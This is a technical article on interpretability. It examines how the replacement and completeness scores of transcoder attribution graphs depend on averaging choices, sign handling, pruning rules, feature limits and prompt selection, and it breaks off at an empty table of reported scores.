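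The relation can also help interpret changes in the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose as conversations got longer. One of its tentative explanations is that embeddings may have a smaller share of total influence in longer contexts. If total influence covers every node a walk can reach, it equals $N$, and the embeddings' share is $R/N$. That share can fall while the replacement score rises, but only if walks get longer, which would also help raise completeness. If the total covers only embeddings and errors, the embeddings' share is the replacement score itself, which rose, so the explanation can't work.

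### Choosing between the scores

The replacement score measures how much of the output a reader could trace all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node. It suits claims about a whole mechanism, such as the claim that the model writes "DAG" because of the first letters of three words in the prompt. The completeness score measures what share of a typical important node's inputs a reader could inspect. It is more relevant to someone exploring the graph one node at a time.

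Neither average is a good guide to a particular node. In a graph where $N$ is 4, consider a feature that has an influence of 0.4 and gets 80% of its input from errors. A backward walk ends at one of those errors with probability 0.32, so the feature contributes 0.32 to the gap between the replacement score and 1, but only 0.08 to the gap between the completeness score and 1. The graph could have a completeness score of 0.9 even though most of this feature's input is unknown. A claim about what activates the feature should therefore include the feature's own non-error share, $f_v$.

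Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in their dictionaries and to find prompts on which the method does badly. They don't treat either score as a fundamental quantity to optimize, which seems right, since completeness can rise just because a graph has longer paths. Replacement doesn't have this problem, so it is usually the more informative score when a study reports only one for whole graphs. Reporting both is better, because together they also give the average walk length.

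### Different averages called completeness

The completeness score depends on which nodes the average includes. Code can easily omit the logit by mistake, because the logit's entry in its own row of $B$ is zero. It can also easily include embeddings and error nodes by mistake, because it often works on all rows of the matrix at once. These nodes have no inputs, so their error share is zero, and code that subtracts this share from 1 counts them as fully explained.

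| Nodes in the average | Completeness in the example | Formula for $1 - C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.750 | $(1 - R - \varepsilon)/(N - 1)$ |
| Features and logit | 0.774 | $(1 - R)/N$ |
| All nodes | 0.847 | $(1 - R)/(N + 1)$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the logit's inputs that comes directly from errors (0.2 in the example). The all-nodes formula has $N + 1$ because the influences of embeddings and errors always sum to 1, so these nodes add 1 to the total weight without adding any unexplained inputs.

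If the logit gets all its inputs from error nodes, the graph explains nothing. Replacement is 0, and completeness should be 0 too. But averaging over all nodes gives a completeness of 0.5, because the logit scores 0 and the error nodes, which have the same total weight, score 1.

The choice of nodes to include in the average can also change which of two graphs has the higher completeness score. Suppose graph A has a replacement score of 0.60 and an average walk of 2 edges, and graph B has a replacement score of 0.46 and an average walk of 3. If the average includes only the features and the logit, completeness is 0.80 for A and 0.82 for B. If it includes all nodes, completeness is 0.867 for A and 0.865 for B. Including all nodes raises completeness more in shallow graphs, so it can favour CLTs in a comparison with PLTs.

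This matters when comparing results from Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library with results from the formula that Zhuo and colleagues use. If the library's completeness average includes every node, its values will be higher than the formula's for the same graph, unless the graph has no error nodes. The library calculates influence in graph.py, and running the small example through the code is a quick test. The result should be 0.847 if the average includes every node and 0.774 if it follows the formula.

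Another variation changes which features count as explained. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report scores from Neuronpedia, a public website where people can make and annotate attribution graphs. They scored subgraphs, in which a person or program has selected some features and sorted them into labelled groups. Only influence through these grouped features counts as explained.

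One example is an attribution graph of the open model Gemma-2-2B completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A program put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, and the resulting subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person's annotated subgraph contained only 21 features in five groups and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

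The human subgraph's low replacement score reflects both the transcoder's errors and the influence of features that the annotator left out, so it does not mean that the transcoder missed 70% of the computation. The annotator may still have chosen well. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" for the other 49 states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the program's groups and 38 with the human ones.

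Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their hand-picked subgraphs, which often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises a maths problem in a prompt about addition. A subgraph's score therefore mainly measures how much the selection covers. Comparing it with a full graph's score would confuse the choice to leave features out with a failure of the transcoder.

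### Other meanings of completeness

The word "completeness" already had another meaning in research on circuits before attribution graphs. In that research, a circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads, that researchers think is responsible for a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* credits Wang and colleagues (2023) with three criteria for judging a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They applied these to a circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

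Faithfulness means that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains that testing this involves removing every component outside the circuit. Completeness asks for more. If $S$ is the circuit, $M$ the model and $P$ a measure of performance, then for every set of components $K$ within the circuit, the difference

$$\big|\,P(S \setminus K) - P(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

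should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond in the same way when researchers remove the same parts from both.

This test can reveal backup components that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model scores 3.0 on some task and a proposed circuit scores 2.9, so the circuit is faithful. Removing one attention head lowers the model's score only to 2.5, because a second head compensates. The circuit doesn't include the second head, so the same removal lowers its score to 0.2. The difference of 2.3 shows that the circuit is incomplete. A full check would cover every possible set $K$, but a circuit with 20 components has more than a million such sets, so researchers have to search for the ones that cause the largest differences.

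The completeness score is calculated from the edges of one attribution graph for one prompt, without removing any components. A graph could score 1.0 and still fail the test of Wang and colleagues, because a feature that becomes active only after another is removed has no node in the graph.

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. In work on these methods, completeness means that the contributions add up to the output, or to the difference between that output and the output on a baseline input. An attribution graph automatically meets a similar requirement at each feature and logit, no matter how many of the incoming edges come from error nodes.

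## How do positive and negative contributions change the score?

The calculations so far took the absolute value of every edge weight, so both scores ignore whether an edge raises or lowers its target. Ameisen and colleagues also allow clamping negative weights to zero instead. A third option is to keep the signs and divide each edge weight by the net sum of the weights into its target.

No published study seems to report replacement or completeness scores for the same graphs under both absolute values and clamping, so nobody knows how much the choice matters in practice. Small examples show it can matter a lot.

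### Three small graphs

In each graph below, features and error nodes feed the logit directly, and every feature gets all its input from prompt tokens, so the replacement score is the features' share of the logit's inputs.

| Graph | Edges into the logit | Absolute values | Clamped | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cancel | feature +6, errors +5 and −5 | 0.375 | 0.545 | 1 |
| Features cancel | features +5 and −5, error +1 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0 |
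| Feature and error nearly cancel | feature +5, error −4.9 | 0.505 | 1 | 50 |

When the two errors cancel, the logit is 6, which is exactly what the feature contributes. The absolute-value score is still only 0.375 because it includes 10 units of error input that have no net effect, so it understates the feature's net role. Some caution is reasonable, since nobody knows what the two errors contain or whether they would cancel on a similar prompt.

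When the features cancel, the logit is 1, and all of it comes from the error node. The absolute-value score is still 0.909, which greatly overstates the features' net contribution. A reader could inspect all the features in this graph and still not know why the logit is above zero.

In the last graph the logit is only 0.1. The feature contributes 50 times that amount and the error −49 times, so the signed shares add up to 1 but are useless as shares. They are also unstable. If the error were −5.1 instead of −4.9, the logit would be −0.1 and the feature's signed share would change from 50 to −50, while its absolute-value share would only fall from 0.505 to 0.495.

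### How far apart the scores can be

The three shares are related by simple formulas. Let $q$ be the fraction of a target's total absolute input that is negative. Let $s_+$ be the features' share of the positive input and $s_-$ their share of the negative input. Then

$$\text{absolute} = (1-q)\,s_+ + q\,s_-, \qquad \text{clamped} = s_+, \qquad \text{signed} = \frac{(1-q)\,s_+ - q\,s_-}{1-2q}$$

At a single target, the absolute and clamped shares therefore differ by at most $q$. They are equal if features supply the same fraction of the positive and negative inputs. The signed share has $1-2q$ in its denominator, so it can grow without limit as the positive and negative inputs approach equal magnitude.

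The gap between the two replacement scores can widen over several steps. Clamping removes negative edges from the backward random walk. Suppose 10% of every node's absolute input is negative and no walk has more than four steps. Then at least $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of walks under absolute values avoid negative edges, and these walks are also possible under clamping. The two scores can therefore differ by at most 0.34. Longer walks allow a larger difference, so the choice between absolute values and clamping could matter more for PLTs than for CLTs.

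Researchers could report the average $q$ next to a score. This would require no extra runs of the model, because the adjacency matrix still has its signs before normalization. If the average is low, the choice between absolute values and clamping hardly matters for that graph.

### What a signed score would mean

In the worked example from the earlier sections, which has features $f_1$ and $f_2$ and three error nodes, the only negative edge runs from $e_1$ to $f_1$ and has weight −1.

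| Treatment | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.525 | 0.774 |
| Clamped | 0.650 | 0.833 |
| Signed | 0.900 | 0.952 |

The signed replacement score of 0.9 is the fraction of its original value that the logit keeps when we set all three errors to zero. Feature $f_1$ rises from 2 to 3 because nothing now pushes it down. Feature $f_2$ stays at 4 because the extra unit from $f_1$ makes up for the unit it loses from $e_2$. The logit gets 3 from $f_2$ and 1.5 from $f_1$, so it falls from 5 to 4.5.

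The signed replacement score is the fraction of the logit that would remain if the errors were removed. This assumes that no feature crosses its threshold, that attention patterns and normalization stay frozen, and that the model and transcoder add no constant terms. The absolute-value score can't be interpreted this way. It measures how much of the total activity in the graph traces back to the prompt, including activity that has no net effect.

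Near-cancellation at a feature in the middle of the graph does not distort the signed score. The feature's signed input shares are very large, but its activation is close to zero, so its edges to later nodes are proportionally small and the two effects offset each other exactly. The score's reliability depends on the size of the final target. A likely token's logit is usually well above the vocabulary average, so the signed score may often be usable for a single logit. It is least reliable for the difference between two logits when the two are nearly equal, a case researchers often want to explain.

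### Errors cancel before anyone takes absolute values

Taking absolute values also affects features and errors differently. Each layer and position has a single error node. Parts of the error may raise a later feature's activation while others lower it, but the edge between them carries only the net effect. Features at the same layer and position have separate edges, so their opposing contributions both count in full.

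For example, suppose one feature and one error each contribute +1 to the logit. The feature share is 0.5. Now replace the feature with two features that contribute +3 and −2. Their sum is still +1, so the reconstruction and the error don't change, but the feature share rises to 5/6, or 0.833. With clamping, the share still rises, but only to 0.75. The signed share stays at 0.5.

In a more extreme case, two features are always active together and write exactly opposite vectors, so the pair adds nothing to the reconstruction. But if the pair contributes +10 and −10 in the original example, the absolute-value share rises from 0.5 to 0.955. Training discourages such pairs because it penalises activation. Milder cancellation could still be common, for instance when one feature represents a general concept and another corrects it for a particular context. Trained dictionaries with more active features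 offer more chances for this, although they usually also differ in reconstruction quality.

The same reasoning suggests that absolute values put CLTs at a slight disadvantage. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, an edge from a CLT feature combines what the feature writes at several layers. If it contributes +3 through one layer and −2 through the next, its edge is +1. Two PLT features making the same contributions would have separate edges of +3 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 5, five times as much. This effect can't explain why CLTs get higher replacement scores than PLTs, because it works in the opposite direction.

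All of this follows from the definitions, and it says nothing about how much cancellation real graphs contain. One experiment could measure this by giving features the same treatment as errors:

1. For each target, add up the signed edges from all features at the same layer and position.
2. Take the absolute value of that sum, and divide it among those features in proportion to their absolute edge weights.
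3. Normalize the inputs as usual and recompute both scores.

In the example with edges of +3 and −2, this grouping returns the feature share to 0.5. Measuring the change in the replacement score on real graphs would show how much the score depends on counting features separately. The grouping is less natural for CLTs, whose features write to many layers, so it would be better to start with PLT graphs.

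A second experiment could test how sensitive the scores are by replacing each feature in a trained transcoder with two copies that share its encoder. If the original decoder vector is $d$, the copies would have decoder vectors $d/2 + r$ and $d/2 - r$ for some vector $r$. These sum to $d$, so the reconstruction and errors stay the same for any $r$. The scores also stay the same when $r$ is zero. Any change in the scores as $r$ grows comes from how they count contributions, not from a better transcoder.

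### What clamping loses

Clamping removes inhibition, in which one feature prevents or reduces another's activation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case from Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about known entities, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as the invented "Michael Batkin". Explaining why the model sometimes makes up an answer requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

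Suppressed features have no nodes in the graph unless researchers already suspect that they matter and add them by hand. If researchers add a suppressed "can't answer" feature, absolute values keep the known-entity features that suppress it among its inputs. Clamping negative contributions to zero would delete those edges and leave only the positive inputs, which were not enough to activate the feature.

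This circuit wouldn't affect the scores under either treatment, though. An inactive feature's outgoing edges are zero, so it has no influence on the logit. The scores can reflect inhibition only if the inhibited node is still active or is a logit.

In another example, Anthropic's 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph's edges show basketball features raising the logit for "basketball" and lowering the one for "football". In a graph for "football", clamping negative edges would remove the direct evidence that basketball features inhibit that answer.

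Clamping also removes some paths that support the output. If feature A suppresses feature B, and B lowers the logit, then A raises the logit through B. Both edges on this path are negative, so clamping deletes them. Taking absolute values keeps the path but doesn't distinguish it from one that lowers the logit.

A feature's influence also depends on when the signs are removed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a feature's signed contribution to the logit, then ranks features by its absolute value. Ameisen and colleagues instead remove the sign of every edge before adding up paths. If a feature raises the logit by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another, its total signed contribution is zero, so it would rank last. Removing the signs first would give it a large influence. When Ameisen and colleagues compared influence between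 features with the effects of removing them, they also took the absolute value of the effects, so that test did not check direction.

Research on circuits offers some evidence that the signs of contributions carry useful information. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, studied how to choose a circuit's edges from scores that estimate each edge's effect on a task. They report that choosing edges by absolute value alone often produces circuits that misrepresent the model's behaviour. They instead reserve a fixed proportion of the circuit for edges with strongly positive scores and choose the rest by absolute value.

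On its own, this remedy brought circuits closer to the model's behaviour in three of six combinations of model and task and took them further away in the other three, even on the data the team had used to choose the proportion. The team also found that 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 on indirect object identification, and 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, changed sign from one sample of the task data to another. These edge scores are not the linear contributions in an attribution graph, but the finding is a reason to be careful about averaging the graph's signed values over prompts, since opposite signs would cancel.

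### The same choice in relevance propagation

The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, an earlier method, has the same problem with small totals because it uses signed shares. Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed the method in 2015 to explain the decisions of image classifiers. It works backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn.

One common fix, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the size of the denominator. Another, the alpha-beta rule, handles positive and negative inputs separately. Let $A^+$ stand for the positive weights into target $v$ and $A^-$ for the sizes of the negative ones. Source $u$ then receives the share

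$$\alpha\,\frac{A^+_{v,u}}{\sum_{u'} A^+_{v,u'}} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{A^-_{v,u}}{\sum_{u'} A^-_{v,u'}}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this is the same as clamping. Applying the rules to the three small graphs gives these feature shares:

| Rule | Errors cancel | Features cancel | Feature and error nearly cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (signed) | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Epsilon, with a constant of 1 | 0.857 | 0 | 4.55 |
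| Alpha 1, beta 0 (clamped) | 0.545 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 1.09 | 0.667 | 2 |

The epsilon rule limits extreme values, but the shares no longer add up to 1. In the last graph, the feature gets 4.55 and the error gets −4.45, which add up to only 0.1, so about nine tenths of the output is unaccounted for. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the shares add up to 1 as long as the target has inputs of both signs, and no share can go above 2 or below −1. However, the absolute values of the shares can add up to 3 at every step, so they can still grow very large along a long path. The result also depends on $\alpha$, and nothing in the graph determines its value.

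*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version of relevance propagation, to compute the edges in its attribution graphs. Its features describe only how fine-tuning changed a model's MLPs, and the edges between features pass through the original model's MLPs. The graphs need no error nodes because the paper traces text that the model with the adapters produced. The replacement score for such a graph would be 1 however positive and negative contributions were treated, even though the original MLPs remain unexplained.

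### Checking that the contributions add up

Some researchers do use signed contributions. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built attribution graphs for diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Each of their graphs explains the value of one feature, not an output token. They subtract the constant part of this value, which comes from terms such as biases, and check whether the signed contributions add up to the rest. If $h$ is the feature's preactivation and $b$ is the constant part, the relative residual is

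$$\delta = \frac{\left|\sum_u A_{u} - (h - b)\right|}{|h - b|}$$

where $A_u$ is the contribution of source $u$. The residual would be zero in exact arithmetic if the graph contained every edge. In practice, the authors drop very small contributions to keep the graphs manageable, and these add up.

For the image model FLUX.1[schnell], the median residual before pruning was 6.5% for features that process the image and 4.2% for features that process the text prompt. It was much higher for two other models, at 20.3% for FLUX.1[dev] and 42.6% for SD3.5-medium.

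According to the paper, small targets account for most of this gap. The median amount missing from the FLUX.1[dev] graphs was 2.55, less than the 3.10 missing from the FLUX.1[schnell] image graphs, but the median target value was only 11.8, compared with 50.5. For SD3.5-medium, the target value was below 2 in 45 of 80 graphs, and the median residual for the other 35 was 26.5%. Signed shares have the same weakness because they also divide by a net value that can be close to zero.

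Cancellation can also make the residual look better than it should. If a graph's contributions add up to slightly more than the target, removing a positive edge brings the total closer to it. Pruning lowered the median residual for SD3.5-medium from 42.6% to 41.1%, although it removed information. Pruning also reduced the residual for some targets on FLUX.1[schnell], and Mazur and colleagues call such improvements an artifact.

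The residual can't substitute for the replacement score, because it counts error nodes as part of the explanation. Signed shares separate features from errors, and their averages across 86 FLUX.1[schnell] graphs are as follows.

| Target | Features | Errors | Input embeddings | Dropped edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features (35 graphs) | 84.1% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| Image features (51 graphs) | 46.1% | 30.1% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

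The errors here include features whose own inputs were not computed. Features had an average share of 61.6% over all 86 graphs. Pooling the graphs, which gives large targets more weight, produces 60.9%, so a few tiny targets probably did not distort the average. These shares cover only edges that lead directly into the target, so unlike a replacement score, they do not show how much of the features' own input came from errors.

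Mazur and colleagues return to absolute values when they rank nodes for pruning, but first they add up each feature's signed contributions across all positions in the image or prompt, and do the same for the errors at each layer. A feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another can therefore end up with a small edge and a low rank. They add up positions only after building the full graph, because otherwise a feature whose contributions cancelled might never enter it.

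## How do pruning and the choice of prompts change the score?

Researchers usually remove most of an attribution graph's nodes and edges before reading it, and for long prompts they may not compute all of them. Both practices can change the scores a lot, even when the model, transcoder and prompt stay the same. Average scores also depend on the choice of prompts, because transcoders reconstruct some kinds of text much better than others.

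### The two pruning steps

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the logits, and keep the most influential ones until they hold about 80% of the total influence.
2. Score each edge between the remaining nodes (its input share times its target's influence), and keep the highest-scoring edges until they hold about 98% of the total score.

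The authors chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning at these settings typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues uses the same defaults, although a code example in their paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95.

Keeping 80% of total influence doesn't mean explaining 80% of the output, because the influences of features overlap and the total is usually well above 1. In the small example from the earlier sections, with one token, two features and three error nodes, the total is 2.1.

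| Node | Influence on the logit | Cumulative share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $f_2$ | 0.600 | 28.6% |
| Token | 0.525 | 53.6% |
| $f_1$ | 0.500 | 77.4% |
| $e_3$ | 0.200 | 86.9% |
| $e_2$ | 0.150 | 94.0% |
| $e_1$ | 0.125 | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps nodes whose cumulative share is at most 80%. An implementation has to exempt the logits, which have no influence on themselves and would otherwise rank last. Here the pseudocode keeps $f_2$, the token and $f_1$, and removes all three error nodes. The pruned graph looks fully explained, although 47.5% of the logit's influence still comes from errors.

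### Why removed nodes count as errors

In this example, recalculating the input shares using only the surviving nodes would make both scores 1. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting every pruned node as an error when they score a pruned graph. The three removed nodes were already errors, so the scores stay at 0.525 for replacement and 0.774 for completeness.

This rule is easy to break by accident. The pseudocode for pruning edges recalculates the input shares of the graph it receives, which by then contains only the surviving nodes. A score calculated from the resulting matrix would be too high.

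Lowering the node threshold to 0.6 removes $f_1$ as well. Because $f_1$ now counts as an error, replacement falls to 0.15 and completeness to 0.469. Recalculating the shares without the removed nodes would still give 1 for both scores.

Under this rule, pruning cannot raise either score. Turning a feature into an error ends some walks early, so fewer walks reach the prompt and the average walk gets shorter. Completeness then falls too, by the formula that links the two scores.

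Ameisen and colleagues show how the node threshold affects a graph for another invented acronym, where the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG".

| Node threshold | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Each further node pruned lowers completeness more than the last. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. Going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node, ten times as much. A reader who can manage 137 nodes gets a much fuller account than one who stops at 55, but would gain little more from 236.

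### What a pruned score measures

A graph's score depends on how much the transcoder missed and, if the graph is pruned, on how much the researcher removed. The acronym graph gives a rough idea of how much each matters. Pruning can't raise completeness, so the unpruned graph must score at least 0.87. At the default threshold, the graph scores 0.70, which is 0.30 below a perfect score. The transcoder's errors can explain at most 0.13 of that gap, so pruning accounts for at least 0.17, more than half.

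It is therefore a mistake to compare one study's pruned scores with another's unpruned scores, or to judge a transcoder by a pruned score. Ameisen and colleagues report averages for unpruned graphs, but the example graphs they give readers to explore are pruned to the default threshold.

Even when two graphs are both pruned, their scores may be calculated by different rules. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder designs on GPT-2. When they prune a feature, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values, so the feature's contribution and the error can cancel.

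For example, suppose a logit gets +3 from one feature, +2 from another and −2 from an error at the same layer and position as the second feature. Both features get all their input from the prompt. The table shows how pruning the second feature changes the replacement score.

| Treatment of the second feature | Error input to the logit | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | −2 | 0.714 |
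| Pruned, counted as a separate error | +2 and −2 | 0.429 |
| Pruned, added to the existing error | 0 | 1 |

In the extreme case, adding the pruned feature to the existing error makes the graph look perfect even though it has lost a feature. In general, the merged error is never larger than the sum of the two separate errors. Lindsey and colleagues' rule therefore always gives scores at least as high as Ameisen and colleagues' rule on the same pruned graph.

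There is a good argument for merging, at least with PLTs. If the transcoder had never learned the pruned feature, the feature's contribution would have been part of the error at that layer and position, so the merged graph is the one this smaller transcoder would have produced. With CLTs the match is only approximate, because a feature writes to several layers and its contribution would have been spread over several error nodes.

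### Graphs that researchers build only in part

The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the size of the adjacency matrix grows with the square of that number. Hanna and colleagues therefore let users limit the number of features whose incoming edges the library computes, with a default limit of 7,500.

The share of active features that a fixed limit keeps depends on the transcoder. The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model averages 88 active features per token, so a limit of 7,500 would keep all the active features for a prompt of about 85 tokens. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 4,096 features for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. The PLTs for this model allow up to 128 active features per layer for each token, or 4,096 per token across all layers.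 If every PLT reached that maximum on a 100-token prompt, the graph would include only about 1% of the active features. These would be the most influential ones, so they would account for far more than 1% of the influence.

Ameisen and colleagues count a feature as an error until they have computed its incoming edges, so their scores can only rise as they compute more of the graph. The score of an unfinished graph is therefore a lower bound on the score of the full graph.

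The circuit-tracer documentation lists the limit on features but does not specify how omitted features enter the scores. If they stay in the matrix as errors, the library's scores are lower limits too. If the library deletes them before normalization, the remaining inputs of each target are scaled up to fill the gap, and the scores are higher. In the small example, omitting $f_1$ gives these results:

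| Treatment of $f_1$ | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Computed in full | 0.525 | 0.774 |
| Counted as an error | 0.150 | 0.469 |
| Deleted before normalization | 0.375 | 0.643 |

Deleting a feature from a target's inputs treats it as being as well explained as the target's other inputs, including errors. In the example, this lowers the score because $f_1$ is better explained than the rest. Deletion can also raise the score. Suppose a logit gets 6 from a feature that traces fully to the prompt, 2 from a feature that traces fully to errors, and 2 directly from an error. The true replacement score is 0.6, but deleting the second feature gives 0.75.

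Users can check from the graph itself whether omitted features are counted as errors or dropped. The signed edges into a feature should add up to its preactivation, apart from constant terms. If they do on a complete graph but not on one that reached the feature limit, the omitted features were dropped. Users can also build graphs for the same short prompt with progressively lower limits. If omitted features count as errors, neither score can rise as the limit falls, so a rise in either score means they aren't counted as errors.

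The limit also makes it harder to compare prompts of different lengths. A longer prompt has more active features, so a fixed limit leaves out a larger fraction of them. If the omitted features count as errors, the score may fall with length even if the transcoder handles long text just as well. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, however, found that both scores rose with length in conversations.

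### Scores for hand-picked subgraphs

Birardi and Paulo report subgraph scores from Neuronpedia. These work like pruned scores, except that a person or program chooses the features to keep. They depend only on which features are in the subgraph, so sorting the same features into different groups, or giving every group the wrong label, would leave both scores unchanged.

The simplest way to get a high subgraph score is to choose the features with the most influence. Birardi and Paulo used this kind of selection as a baseline when they tried to make the model answer "Austin" for other states. It worked for at most 6 of the 49 states, compared with 40 for the program's groups and 38 for the human groups. Yet the features it amplified had 1.09 to 2.93 times as much influence as those in the program's groups.

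One likely reason is that many influential features are active whichever state the prompt is about. A feature for "the next word is a capital city" helps produce the answer, but swapping it for the same feature from another prompt does nothing. Such features raise a subgraph's score without helping to explain why the answer is Austin rather than Sacramento.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers could study families of related prompts and set aside the features that appear in all of them. They often leave such features out of their own diagrams, which are not scored. A score for the remaining features would be more informative about the interesting part of the computation, but they leave this to future work.

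### Which prompts go into an average

Ameisen and colleagues averaged their scores over 260 short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books. They again kept only correct predictions made with less than 80% confidence. One passage, which reads like a patent, breaks off after "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

The filter could raise or lower the average. Very confident predictions may be easy to explain, for example when the model completes a common phrase, so leaving them out could lower the average. Wrong predictions may be more common on unusual text, which transcoders tend to reconstruct badly, so leaving them out could raise it. Scoring a random sample of tokens without the filter would show which effect is larger.

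Chance affects the average score less than the choice of passages does. If the scores of individual graphs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 260 graphs would have a standard error of only 0.006. But this standard error applies only to passages that pass the same filter. Ameisen and colleagues also used simple prompts such as "5 + 3 =" to develop their method, and an average over those could be quite different. Lindsey and colleagues also used 260 prompts, which they describe as curated, so using the same number does not make the averages comparable.

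### The first token in GPT-2

In GPT-2, the residual stream has an unusually large norm at the first token, whatever that token is. Lindsey and colleagues found that this distorted their evaluation. They put an end-of-text marker in front of each prompt to occupy the first position, and excluded the marker from attribution. The marker did not affect GPT-2's prediction loss.

One unusual position can dominate a score, which then mostly measures how well the transcoder handles that position. Suppose a target gets 6 units of input from features and 4 from errors at ordinary positions, so the feature share is 0.6. If the first position adds 40 units from features and 10 from errors, the share rises to 0.77. If it instead adds 10 from features and 40 from errors, the share falls to 0.27.

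Other models may need similar care. Zhao and colleagues removed the activations of the marker that begins each text from the training data for their Llama transcoders, because including them made training less stable. A transcoder not trained on this position may reconstruct it badly, so it is worth checking how much of a graph's error influence comes from there.

### A refusal that the graph can't trace

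A score that flags prompts on which the method does badly could save a lot of work, because an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph, according to an estimate cited by Birardi and Paulo. The scrambled malware request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused is the kind of prompt such a score should flag, because error nodes on the scrambled words hide the cause of the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes prevent them from tracing important circuits in many other cases too.

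A score for the whole graph could still fail to reveal the problem. Suppose 60% of the influence on the model's first word runs through features for conversation format, which trace back to the markers that separate the speakers. The other 40% runs through refusal features, whose inputs trace back almost entirely to errors. The replacement score is about 0.6, close to the 0.61 that Ameisen and colleagues report for one of their example CLT graphs, but the graph doesn't show why the model refused.

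The influence matrix $B$ can provide a more specific warning sign. The sum of a feature's row over the prompt tokens is the share of that feature's input that traces back to the prompt. In the small example, this share is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.625 for $f_2$. For a refusal feature in the malware graph, it would presumably be close to zero.

Researchers can also add up error influence for each token position. In the malware graph, it should be concentrated on the scrambled words. If another graph had the same overall score but its errors were spread evenly over the prompt, a reader might still be able to trace the main steps.

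### Error influence and mistakes in reasoning

Error influence might also help predict or detect a model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tested whether attribution graphs contain signs of mistakes in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before giving an answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve arithmetic, logic and school-level word problems, and labelled each step as correct or incorrect. They then built a graph at the last token of each step and trained a classifier on many measurements of the graphs, including the total and average influence of error nodes, the activations of features, the number of edges and the model's confidence.

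The table gives the probability that the classifier ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. The baselines use the model's output probabilities or its internal activations, without a graph.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| Word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 |

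These results are less impressive for practical use, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were incorrect. To catch 95% of these errors, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, it would find about 11 of the 12 errors and raise about 366 false alarms.

It is also unclear how much error influence contributed. When Zhao and colleagues removed all the measurements of node influence and activation, the arithmetic result fell from 0.925 to 0.883, and false alarms rose from 37% to 49% of correct steps. This was the largest drop from removing any of their three groups of measurements. But the group also includes how strongly features activate and which layers they are in, and either could have caused the drop.

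The measure differs from the replacement score. Zhao and colleagues took most of their measurements on pruned graphs, so their total may leave out many small error nodes. Any warning threshold would probably need to change from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 0.570 on word problems, worse than the best baseline.

A simpler experiment would rank the same steps by their unpruned replacement scores alone, using graphs with no limit on the number of features. If incorrect steps tended to score lower than correct steps of similar length and confidence, the score would be a useful warning sign by itself.

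## What scores have been reported, and can they be compared?

Excluding those for hand-picked subgraphs, the replacement scores in the table below range from 0.37 to about 0.8, and the completeness scores range from 0.78 to about 0.95. The highest values come from *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for training CLTs. A dash means that the study doesn't give that detail alongside its scores.

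| Study | Date | Model | Dictionary | L0 | Prompts | Pruned | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
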